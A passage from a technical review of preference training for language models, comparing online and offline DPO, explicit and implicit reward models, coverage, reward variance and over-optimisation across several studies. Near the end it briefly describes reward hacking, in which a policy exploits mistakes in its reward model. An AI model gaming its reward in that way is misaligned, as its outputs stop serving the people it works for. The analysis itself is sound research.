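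Swamy and colleagues instead offer evidence about network size. They find that small reward models pick summaries about as well as large ones do, and they add in the later version of the paper that a larger policy does improve the results. They infer that judging summaries takes a smaller network than writing them. But a larger policy may write better summaries simply because it learned more in pre-training.

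Their validation scores offer a more direct comparison, because there both kinds of model do the same job:

| Parameters | Explicit | Implicit, reference-free | Implicit, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 0.593 | 0.567 | 0.526 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.610 | 0.598 | 0.545 |

If an implicit reward model has to represent a more complicated function, it should gain more from a larger network. The reference-free model does gain more than the explicit model, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.026 to 0.012. The DPO model gains only slightly more than the explicit model, so their gap hardly changes. The explicit model also improves with size, which suggests that the smaller network had not captured everything there was to learn. With only two network sizes, these results are weak evidence for the premise.

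Swamy and colleagues take the premise that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples entirely from other research, none of which is about reward models or policies trained on preferences. They cite work on gradient descent's tendency to find solutions with small weights, networks' tendency to learn slowly varying functions first, and several other effects. "Simple" also has different meanings across these studies, but the argument works only if the word has the same meaning in both premises. A function that a small circuit can compute may be very hard to learn, as in the earlier example of checking whether a string has an even number of ones in secret positions.

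Whether a simple reward narrows the search for a policy depends on how the second stage works. Swamy and colleagues use the DPO loss for this stage, on new pairs labelled by the reward model. It therefore searches the same set of policies as offline DPO, and in their main comparison it takes the same number of gradient steps. If choosing among all those policies requires more comparisons than the dataset contains, the second stage should face the same shortage. It may do better because its pairs are more informative, but that advantage would not come from having fewer policies to consider. Each new pair contrasts the best and worst of 25 samples from the policy, and the labels follow a single consistent rule, while the original human labels are noisy.

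One could test this by scoring the original responses with the reward model, without drawing new samples, and training the policy so that its log-ratios match the differences in score. Much of the benefit should survive if it comes from the simplicity of the reward, but it should largely disappear if it comes from the new pairs.

Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against H6 than against the other explanations. H6 can be tested. If it is right, two-stage training should lose its advantage when the reward is as complicated as the policy, or when there are enough comparisons to determine the policy everywhere. The advantage should grow on tasks that require longer planning, such as conversations with many turns.

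## Experiments that compare online and offline training

Swamy and colleagues tested the simple-reward hypothesis and several competing explanations by comparing offline and online DPO on small language models that summarise Reddit posts.

### Win rates on Reddit summaries

Every run began with a Pythia model that had trained for one pass on 117,000 posts and their summaries. In the offline runs, this model then trained for one pass on the 92,900 preference pairs. In the online runs, a copy of the model was first trained on those pairs as a reward model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt in the preference data, up to 2.3 million in all. The reward model ranked the summaries for each prompt, and the highest and lowest formed a new pair for the DPO loss.

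GPT-4o scored each policy by comparing the policy's summaries of 600 test posts with human-written ones, judging accuracy, coverage and coherence. The table gives the percentage of posts on which GPT-4o preferred the policy's summary, averaged over three training runs.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 30.5 |
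| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the same number of gradient steps, online DPO from the fine-tuned model beat one pass of offline DPO by 6.4 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger. Training offline and then online, for two passes in total, beat two passes of offline DPO by 7.1 points. Both of the 1.4-billion-parameter policies trained online also beat the 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained offline.

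With 600 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points in a single run, so chance is unlikely to explain leads of 6 or 7 points averaged over three runs. Chance could explain why the two online policies swap places between the model sizes, and perhaps the 2.5-point gain from a second offline pass.

GPT-4o was the only judge for the win rates, and online training might happen to produce the kind of summary it rates highly. In the first version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues therefore also scored the policies without a judge. They combined the likelihood of the preference data with the penalty for leaving the reference policy, and estimated the penalty from the policy's own samples. A round of online DPO improved the offline policy on this measure too, so a quirk of GPT-4o is less likely to explain the result. However, the improvement could come from a better fit to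 the preferences or from a smaller penalty, and these would support different explanations.

### What changed besides the reward model

Swamy and colleagues stress that only the training data differed between the offline and online runs, but both the summaries and their labels differed. The offline runs used human-labelled summaries from a wide variety of policies, while the online runs used summaries that the policy itself wrote and a reward model labelled. The simple-reward hypothesis is about the labels, so a benefit from training on the policy's own summaries would not support it.

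The two methods also chose the reference policy differently. Offline DPO always used the fine-tuned model, while online DPO used whichever policy had generated the samples. When online training started from the DPO policy, that policy became the reference, so the trained policy was freer to drift from the fine-tuned model than it would have been in a second offline pass. That freedom could explain part of the 7.1-point lead, but not the 6.4-point lead, because both of those runs used the same reference.

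The online runs also multiplied the logits by ten before computing probabilities, to match the sampling temperature of 0.1. Swamy and colleagues call this standard practice and mention it only for online DPO. If the offline runs left out this scaling, the two losses would respond differently to the same change in the network, even with the same $\beta$ and learning rate.

At a temperature of 0.1, a model nearly always picks its most probable next token, and the evaluation used an even lower temperature of 0.01. The online pairs were therefore much like the summaries the judge later evaluated, whereas the human-labelled pairs probably contained many summaries that the policy would seldom write. This similarity may have helped the online runs regardless of label quality.

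### Adding more prompts

Tang and colleagues (2024) concluded that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues cite the data-processing inequality in response, but they take seriously the possibility that redundant samples save computation. If they do, adding more samples should help further.

To find out, they added the prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data to the online runs. The win rate rose from 56.1 to 56.6 for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 for the larger one, well within the noise. They describe the enlarged dataset as nearly three times the size of the original, but the listed sizes, 92,900 for the original and 117,000 for the addition, give a factor of about 2.3.

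The result shows that adding more samples of the same kind barely improved the policy. It is weaker evidence about the first 92,900 pairs, which may have provided nearly all of the benefit. Swamy and colleagues drew all their samples before training began, so the samples for the added prompts did not reflect how the policy's outputs changed during training. Sampling again partway through would have tested whether including those changes helps.

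### The coverage argument

Another explanation is that offline DPO does a poor job of keeping the policy close to the reference. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, made this argument precise. (Yuda Song, the first author, also led *Mind the Gap*, the study of gains from filtering.)

The penalty in the RLHF objective is an average over responses generated by the current policy, so estimating it requires samples from that policy. Offline DPO has no such samples. Its loss depends only on the responses in the preference pairs, and the policy can move probability to other responses without changing the loss.

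Suppose the reference policy writes A and B half the time each, and C once in a million times. Raters have compared only A and B, and prefer A three times in four. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest for any policy that makes A three times as probable as B, including these two:

| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 75% | 25% | 0.0001% | 0.13 |
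| Second policy | 7.5% | 2.5% | 90% | 12.1 |

DPO does not favor either policy, even though the second almost always writes C, a response that nobody has judged. RLHF would rule out the second policy unless the reward model gave C a very high score. If the reward model's scores differ by at most 3, no policy can gain more than 3 in expected reward, which is too little to offset a penalty of 12.1.

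Song and colleagues express this in terms of coverage, a measure of how well the data represent what a policy might write. A policy is covered with constant $C$ if

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

where the preference data consist of samples from the reference policy. The constant limits how much an error can grow. If a reward model has an average squared error of 0.01 on samples from the reference policy, its average squared error on samples from the new policy is at most $0.01 \times C$.

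They prove that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to guarantee convergence to the best policy, meaning that the bound must hold for every possible policy. Online RLHF needs the bound only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference, because its penalty keeps the policy inside that region. Even this weaker condition may not be useful, because the constant is finite for any given KL limit but can grow exponentially with that limit.

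Taken literally, global coverage is unrealistic for a language model. The reference policy must give at least one of the roughly $10^{249}$ possible 53-token responses a probability of $10^{-249}$ or less. A policy that always wrote that response would need a constant of at least $10^{249}$. DPO works in practice because a neural network cannot adjust each response separately, and what it learns from the pairs carries over to other text. Song and colleagues show that this generalisation can lead DPO to good responses missing from the data. They use the same analysis to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which is desirable if neither is very good and the probability moves to something better.

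The coverage result is consistent with the theorem that RLHF and DPO reach the same policies. In the example, RLHF would also reach the second policy if its explicit reward model scored C about 15.6 higher than A. The equivalence theorem allows such rewards, while Song and colleagues assume that the true reward is bounded.

Their method, HyPO, adds the missing KL penalty to DPO. It applies the DPO loss to the preference pairs and estimates the penalty from fresh samples, which need no labels or reward model. On Reddit summaries, HyPO beat DPO as judged by GPT-4 and also stayed closer to the reference policy. It also did better on chat benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback. Some of DPO's weakness can therefore be fixed without an explicit reward model.

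### Why coverage may not be the whole story

Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes but doubt that it explains the whole difference. They point out that DPO with an added KL penalty still performs worse than fully online methods, and that SimPO performs well without a reference policy. They also cite tasks on which staying close to the reference matters little and online methods still perform better.

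The experiments themselves provide a more direct argument. The offline and online runs used the same loss, with the same built-in form of regularisation. The online runs also drew their samples only once, before training, so neither kind of run could detect the policy drifting towards unfamiliar text. If the lack of continuous sampling were the whole problem, both should have suffered equally.

But using the same loss does not rule out a difference in coverage, because a loss can restrain a policy more effectively on some data than on others. In the online runs, the pairs came from the policy's starting point, so the loss controlled the probabilities of text the policy was likely to write. The human-labelled pairs came from many other policies and may have left much of that text unconstrained.

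### Preference data from a single policy

Swamy and colleagues also considered whether explicit reward models learn better from varied data than implicit ones. Leading reward models train on a broad mixture of data, and the human-labelled pairs contain summaries from many sources. If this explains the online advantage, the advantage should shrink when all the data come from one source.

They built such a dataset by having the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model write two summaries for each post and asking GPT-4o to pick the better one. They then repeated the experiment with these pairs in place of the human-labelled ones:

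| Training | Human-labelled pairs | Pairs from one policy, labelled by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| Online DPO, from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 65.2 |

A round of online training improved the offline policy by 8.4 points, close to the 9.6-point gain with human labels. Swamy and colleagues conclude that varied data cannot explain the advantage. They report no result for a second offline pass on these pairs, so some of the 8.4 points may come from the extra training.

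The middle row is harder to reconcile with the simple-reward hypothesis. When both methods started from the fine-tuned model, the online lead fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the online run amounts to sampling from the same policy and replacing GPT-4o's labels with a reward model's. But if the hypothesis is right, replacing the original labels with those of a simpler learned reward should help. Summarising was no easier relative to judging than before, so the lead should have stayed about the same.

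The lead may have shrunk because much of the original one came from whose summaries the policy trained on. Once the offline run also used the fine-tuned model's own summaries, it lost little by skipping the reward model. The large gain returned only when the samples came from a newer policy, the one that offline DPO had produced. This reading is tentative because the difference between leads of 6.4 and 2.0 points is not much larger than the sampling error in the two comparisons. GPT-4o was also the judge as well as the labeller, which probably helped every policy in the second column and may have helped offline DPO most, because it learned directly from GPT-4o's labels.

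### Two-word summaries

If the hypothesis is right, two-stage training should lose its advantage when the reward is as complicated as the policy. To test this, Swamy and colleagues tried to create two tasks that meet this condition. They used only the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

In the first, the model had to summarise each post in two words, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. Writing such short texts requires little planning. Since no human preferences exist for two-word summaries, GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs, wrote the reference summaries for the test, and judged the results on 6,000 posts.

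The win rate was 6.3% for the fine-tuned model, 21.9% after offline DPO and 23.2% after a further round of online DPO. A gain of 1.3 points is much smaller than in the other experiments, but the win rates are also much lower, which makes points hard to compare. The odds of winning allow a fairer comparison:

| Experiment | Offline DPO | Online DPO from that policy | Rise in the odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
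| Human labels, 1.4 billion parameters | 49.7 | 59.3 | 47% |
| Human labels, 2.8 billion parameters | 54.9 | 59.4 | 20% |
| GPT-4o labels, 1.4 billion parameters | 56.8 | 65.2 | 42% |
| Two-word summaries, 1.4 billion parameters | 21.9 | 23.2 | 8% |

The gain is still the smallest, as the hypothesis predicts. However, shortening the summaries may have made the samples less varied as well as making planning easier. At a temperature of 0.1, a model asked for two words may well write the same two words in most of its 25 attempts. The best and worst summaries would then be nearly or exactly identical, and a pair of identical responses provides no training signal for DPO. Counting the distinct summaries per post would show how serious this problem was.

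The coverage argument also predicts a smaller advantage for online training when responses are short. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token responses, far below $10^{249}$, so a fixed set of pairs leaves fewer of the policy's possible responses unconstrained.

### Word overlap as the reward

For the second task, Swamy and colleagues kept the summaries at full length and made the reward more complicated. They replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. For each training post, they generated 25 summaries with the fine-tuned model and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the preference pair. They trained both the offline policy and the explicit reward model on these pairs, without giving either one the references.

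Offline DPO scored 0.354 on validation posts. A round of online DPO changed this to 0.352, while a second offline pass raised it to 0.358. The gain suggests that the offline policy still had some room to improve, so having reached the maximum does not fully explain why online training failed.

The results do not include a score for the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear how much room there was for improvement. If offline DPO had raised that score by only 0.01, neither method could have learned much from the pairs. It would also help to know the reward model's ranking accuracy, because a reward model that could barely predict ROUGE-L would be useless for labelling new samples, however complex the reward was relative to the policy.

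The argument that ROUGE-L removes the gap between generation and verification also has a weakness, because it assumes the model knows the reference summaries. Neither the reward model nor the policy had seen the validation posts, so neither could have memorised their references. At best, a reward model could learn how much overlap to expect between a summary and what a person would probably write about the post. That expected overlap may be no more complicated than ordinary human preference, and finding a summary that maximises it may still take planning.

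### Another explanation of the two null results

The same pattern might also follow from the dependence of implicit rewards on exact words, though this is an inference that Swamy and colleagues did not test. ROUGE-L measures matching words rather than matching meaning, so a score tied to particular words would be much less of a disadvantage there. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and the training pairs may cover a larger share of the wordings that matter. In both cases an explicit reward model would lose much of its advantage in recognising good responses in unfamiliar words, so there would be less reason to expect it to provide better labels for online training.

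The prediction is less certain for two-word summaries than for ROUGE-L. "Relationship trouble" and "dating problems" mean much the same but share no words. Razin and colleagues' theorem concerns single-token responses, and in their setting an implicit reward model cannot rank unseen synonyms better than chance. Short responses therefore remove the problem only if the training data contain most of the likely wordings.

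Testing one-word answers with many synonyms, some of them absent from training, would help to separate the two explanations. An explicit reward model should have an advantage if word dependence is the explanation, but not if the simple-reward hypothesis is correct, because a one-word answer requires no planning.

### The size of the reward model and the dataset

Swamy and colleagues used best-of-N selection to test reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries from two policies, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 6.9 billion. The small reward models picked summaries about as well as the large ones.

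They did not use the reward models of different sizes to train policies. In training, unlike in best-of-N, the policy changes in response to the reward model's labels and can learn to exploit its mistakes, which may be more common in a small model. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter policy online with the smallest reward model would test more directly whether a small verifier is enough.

In the first version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference pairs, and online DPO from the fine-tuned model stayed 10 to 12 points ahead of offline DPO. This does not match the later version, where the same comparison on the full dataset gives 6.4 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger one. The later version leaves out the dataset-size experiment and does not explain the difference. A change in the offline baseline, the judge's samples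 or the training runs could explain it, but until someone repeats the experiment, 6 points is the safer estimate for the full dataset.

A constant lead, whatever its size, only weakly supports the simple-reward hypothesis, which predicts that the lead will disappear with enough comparisons. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset is far too small to determine the policy for every partial summary, and that the reward model may grow more complicated with more data while remaining simpler than its optimal policy. Both suggestions are possible, but they make the hypothesis compatible with the results whether or not the lead shrinks, at least until the dataset reaches some unknown size.

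Other explanations can account for a constant lead without any such addition. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, RLHF can keep an advantage even with unlimited comparisons if the language model cannot represent the ideal policy. Training on the policy's own outputs could also help by about the same amount at every dataset size, as long as the reward model stays accurate enough.

### A larger model and other tasks

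The experiments on Reddit posts used one main task and trained policies of at most 2.8 billion parameters. Swamy and colleagues cite similar results for online methods in supervised fine-tuning and reasoning, but those studies do not compare reward models and policies trained on the same preference pairs.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline and online DPO with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For open-ended chat, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and Athene-RM-8B, an existing explicit reward model, scored the responses. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a DPO pair. For maths, a program checked each final answer against a known one, and the pairs combined a random correct solution with a random incorrect one.

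The runs differed in how often the model that wrote the responses received the latest weights. In offline training it never did, so all the responses came from the original model. In online training it received them after every update, and in the semi-online runs only after every few updates. Lanchantin and colleagues also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure the quality of chat responses, and Math500 is a set of maths problems. The chat and maths columns come from separate training runs:

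| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on every measure, by 22 to 30 points on AlpacaEval and by 5 points on Math500. It was often sufficient to refresh the weights used to generate responses only occasionally. On Math500, a run that refreshed them every 100 training updates scored 58.9 and did as well as fully online training. DPO and GRPO also gave broadly similar results, which supports Swamy and colleagues' decision to compare data sources with a single loss.

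However, the two groups use the word "online" differently. In Swamy and colleagues' online runs, the starting policy wrote all the responses before training, and a reward model then ranked them. Lanchantin and colleagues would call that offline, so their experiment measures what a policy gains from sampling new responses as it changes. Swamy and colleagues could get that gain only by starting a new round from the DPO policy.

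All the chat runs also optimized against the same reward model, so the simple-reward hypothesis gives no reason to expect a difference between them. Yet the difference was much larger than the one on Reddit summaries. The coverage argument explains it more easily. As the policy moves away from the original model, old responses become less representative of what it now writes, while new ones let the reward model correct the policy's current mistakes. Simpler rewards may add a further advantage, but these runs cannot test that, since none of them trained a policy on human preferences without a reward model.

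The size of the effect on chat is uncertain. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on only 1,000 chat prompts for 1,500 steps, and used the same reward model to choose the best checkpoint. Those conditions may be especially hard on offline training, which keeps learning from the original model's responses. The maths result does not depend on a learned reward model, but the theory can already account for an online advantage there. The program compared each new solution with a known answer, so fresh samples brought new information about correctness.

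## Whether better ranking leads to a better policy

Explicit reward models often rank new responses better than implicit ones, and policies trained online on the explicit models' labels often produce better responses than DPO policies. The popular explanation is that the better ranking causes the better policies. This needs separate evidence, because a policy's quality also depends on which responses it is trained on and how training uses the reward.

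### One starting policy, two sources of labels

Lin and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback with DPO, and trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs. They then put the DPO policy through two rounds of iterative DPO. In each round, the policy answered new prompts, a reward model labelled the answers, and the policy trained on the new pairs. One run used labels from the explicit reward model, and the other used labels from the DPO policy's own implicit reward. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, in per cent, corrected for response length.

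| Source of labels | Original model | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The explicit labels raised the DPO policy's win rate by 3.8 points, and the implicit labels raised it by 1.0. This fits the idea that better ranking produces better policies, since the explicit Gemma-2B model trained on UltraFeedback was also more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data. But Lin and colleagues give no error bars. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 12% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the final gap of 2.7 points could be partly due to chance.

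The two sources of labels also differ in more than accuracy, because the implicit labels come from the policy that is about to train on them. A DPO policy is already soft-optimal for its implicit reward, so if the reference policy and $\beta$ stay the same, a learner that optimised this reward exactly would not change at all. If the developer makes the DPO policy $\pi_1$ the new reference, the new optimum is

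$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1 \exp\Big(\frac{\hat r}{\beta}\Big) \;=\; \frac{\pi_1^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

which is the policy that the same reward would have produced with half the $\beta$. Self-labelling therefore mostly strengthens preferences the policy already has. An explicit reward model makes different mistakes from the policy, so it can correct some of the policy's mistakes even if it is no more accurate overall. To separate accuracy from independence, one could take the labels from a second DPO model trained separately. Singhal and colleagues did something similar in D2PO, where a separate DPO judge worked about as well as an explicit one.

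### Policies that rank well and write badly

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared how well the same policies ranked and wrote responses. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human comparisons, then relabelled the original pairs with its judgements, which they treated as the truth. They trained the offline policies directly on these pairs. For the online policies, they trained a smaller proxy model on the same pairs and used it to label new responses that the policy wrote at every training step. The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters.

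Both kinds of training used the IPO loss. It resembles DPO's loss but pulls the difference between two log-ratios towards a fixed target, whereas DPO's always rewards a larger difference. The golden model judged the results on 2,048 prompts for each of four tasks: summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and general chat.

Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four tasks, and usually did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The gap was largest on summaries and helpful dialogue. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

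When used as implicit reward models, the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed just below 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a policy writes badly because it ranks badly, but the cause could still be that the model labelling its training data ranks badly. A separate model, the proxy, labelled the online policies' training data, and it ranked the responses they wrote during training much more accurately than either kind of policy did. The difference in Lin and colleagues' experiment was also in the labeller's accuracy.

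A soft-optimal policy ranks responses exactly as its reward model does, so in theory the online policies should have ranked well. But none of the trained policies could rank even its own samples significantly better than chance, and Tang and colleagues conclude that all of them were probably far from optimal. Online training raises the probability of good responses among those the policy is likely to write, so the improvement may barely show in a test on a fixed set of older responses.

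The accuracy curves come from single runs. The proxy also takes both responses as input together, which may give it an advantage over an ordinary explicit reward model that scores them one at a time. Tang and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with an ordinary reward model. They also conjecture that ranking by likelihood is a harder optimisation problem and generalises less well, but did not test this.

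### Accurate labels on the wrong responses

In this experiment, the golden model labelled the offline policies' training pairs and also judged the final responses, so every offline label was correct by definition. The online policies learned from the proxy, which made mistakes, and made more of them as the policy moved away from the original data. The online policies still performed better, so the source of the responses must have mattered more than the accuracy of the labels.

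Three further experiments support this. In the first, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and shuffled their order. Training a new policy on the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on general chat. The responses and labels were the same as in the online run, but the responses no longer matched what the policy was currently writing. Light shuffling did no harm, which agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' later finding that updating the generating model occasionally is often enough.

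In the second, fully trained online policies wrote both responses in each pair, and the golden model labelled them. These data combined good responses with perfect labels, but the offline policies trained on them were only slightly better than the starting model. Pairs that matched an early online policy against a late one did not help either, although they differed more in quality than pairs from a single strong policy, which may be too similar for a model to learn much from. The offline policies did better when the starting model wrote at least one of the two responses.

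The third experiment replaced IPO with a loss that trains the policy to imitate the winning response. With this loss, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, so old responses can still be useful. They seem to cause problems when the loss, like DPO's, depends on the contrast between two responses that the policy would rarely write.

In two of the three tasks tested with larger policies, the gap between online training and training on shuffled data narrowed as policy size increased. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly. The largest policies were T5 models with 11 billion parameters. T5 is now an old model family, so the size of the effect in a current model is uncertain.

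These results also bear on the simple-reward hypothesis. The same proxy labelled the shuffled and the ordered pairs, so any benefit from its simplicity should have appeared in both. This strengthens the suspicion that part of the online lead in Swamy and colleagues' experiments came from training on the policy's own summaries.

### Rewards that are too close together

A reward model can rank perfectly and still teach slowly. Suppose a policy writes answers A and B about half the time each, and gibberish once in a million times. Two reward models both rank A above B and B above gibberish:

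| | A | B | Gibberish | Variance under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0.51 | 0.49 | −1 | 0.0001 |
| Second reward model | 0.90 | 0.10 | −1 | 0.16 |

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of responses with above-average rewards, by an amount that depends on how far above average the rewards are. At the start, the gradient that favours A over B is $p_A p_B (r_A - r_B)$, which is 0.005 with the first reward model and 0.2, or 40 times as large, with the second. Rescaling the rewards to the same range would not remove this difference, because most of the first model's range separates gibberish from everything else.

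Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this quantity reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Reward variance measures how far apart the reward model scores the responses that the policy is likely to write. "What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of $-1/3$. For example, dividing the variance by 1,600 multiplies this lower bound by about 12. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score.

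A reward model that separates a weak policy's answers well may give nearly equal scores to everything a strong policy writes, so no single reward model is best for all policies. A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model gives a very high reward to one excellent response. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately.

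Razin, Wang and colleagues used ArmoRM, the classifier that scored well on RewardBench, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the starting policy, a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B. They created a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. They normalised all the rewards to a common scale.

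| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

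Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on a learned reward model beat training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

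The negative correlations are due in large part to the squeezed reward, which is artificial. The five ordinary reward models fall in the same order whether sorted by variance or by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. The choice of test set does matter, since the model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses had the lowest on the policy's. Training with models of this type worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits mistakes in the reward. Most evidence for the ranking claim comes from datasets of responses written by other models, so it may not apply to the responses that matter in training.

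Explicit reward models might give rewards with higher variance than DPO's implicit rewards, which would help policy-gradient training. Razin, Lin and colleagues found that explicit models' scores have larger margins, but they measured those margins between pairs of responses in test sets. Nobody has measured the variance of both kinds of reward on samples from the same policy.

The size of the rewards cannot explain the lead of online DPO in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues. They point out that the DPO loss depends only on which response won, so multiplying every score by a thousand would produce the same training pairs. Best-of-N also depends only on how responses are ranked, and Razin, Wang and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. Even so, overall ranking accuracy is only a rough guide to how well a reward model labels data for online DPO.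 Swamy and colleagues used only the best and worst of 25 summaries, so mistakes in ordering the 23 in between did not affect the training pairs.

### When a more accurate reward model gives a worse policy

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5 with PPO to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The reward models scored relevance, factuality or completeness, and varied in accuracy because they came from different points in training. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality, and from slightly below 50% to about 70% for relevance and completeness. On all three measures, reward models in the middle of the range produced the best policies.

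The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The study judged the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71% were almost the same as those of the best reward models used in training. At that accuracy, they may be unable to tell a good policy from a slightly better one. The study also selected the best results from many combinations of reward model and training length, which can favor runs that did well by chance. All the results come from one dataset with 3,853 training questions.

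Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give feedback that suits the task better. Reward variance explains only some of their results. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that produced the best policy gave rewards that varied more for relevance and completeness but less for factuality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found a similar pattern among leading public reward models, so it isn't unique to T5, but its cause remains unclear.

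### Strong optimisation finds the mistakes

Training a policy against a reward model favors responses with high scores, and some responses score highly because of errors in the reward model. Suppose each score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. A response that scores 4 points above average then has a true quality only 2 points above average, on average. If the errors grow as the policy's responses become less like the reward model's training data, the score can keep rising while the true quality falls.

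This is called over-optimisation, and Tang and colleagues observed it in both kinds of training. As the policies moved away from the starting model, win rates rose and then fell. For the online policies, a likely cause is the proxy's falling accuracy on new responses. The offline policies had no separate reward model to exploit, but they too were fitting a limited set of comparisons, and their win rates also fell. Removing the explicit reward model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

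In Razin, Wang and colleagues' longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes declined, when the policy trained on a learned reward model. More accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy. Accuracy may therefore matter more the longer training lasts, while reward variance matters most at the start. This could make the weaknesses of implicit reward models more harmful in long online runs. If an implicit reward depends on exact words, the policy might learn to produce a phrase that scores well regardless of its meaning. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds, which was too short to test this.

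### Implicit rewards that help in online training

An implicit reward can still provide useful labels. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) proposed DICE, in which a DPO policy labels its own new responses and trains on them for two rounds. DICE used no external reward model and no human comparisons beyond those in the original DPO dataset. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by more than 8 points for both starting models, Zephyr-7B and a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B. The results were competitive with those of explicit reward models trained on the same data.

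Lin and colleagues gained only one point from much the same idea. Their policy had 2 billion parameters, so it may have ranked responses less accurately. DICE also extended the basic recipe with two techniques that its paper describes as critical. The comparison suggests that how a developer uses the implicit reward can matter more than the difference in accuracy between implicit and explicit rewards.

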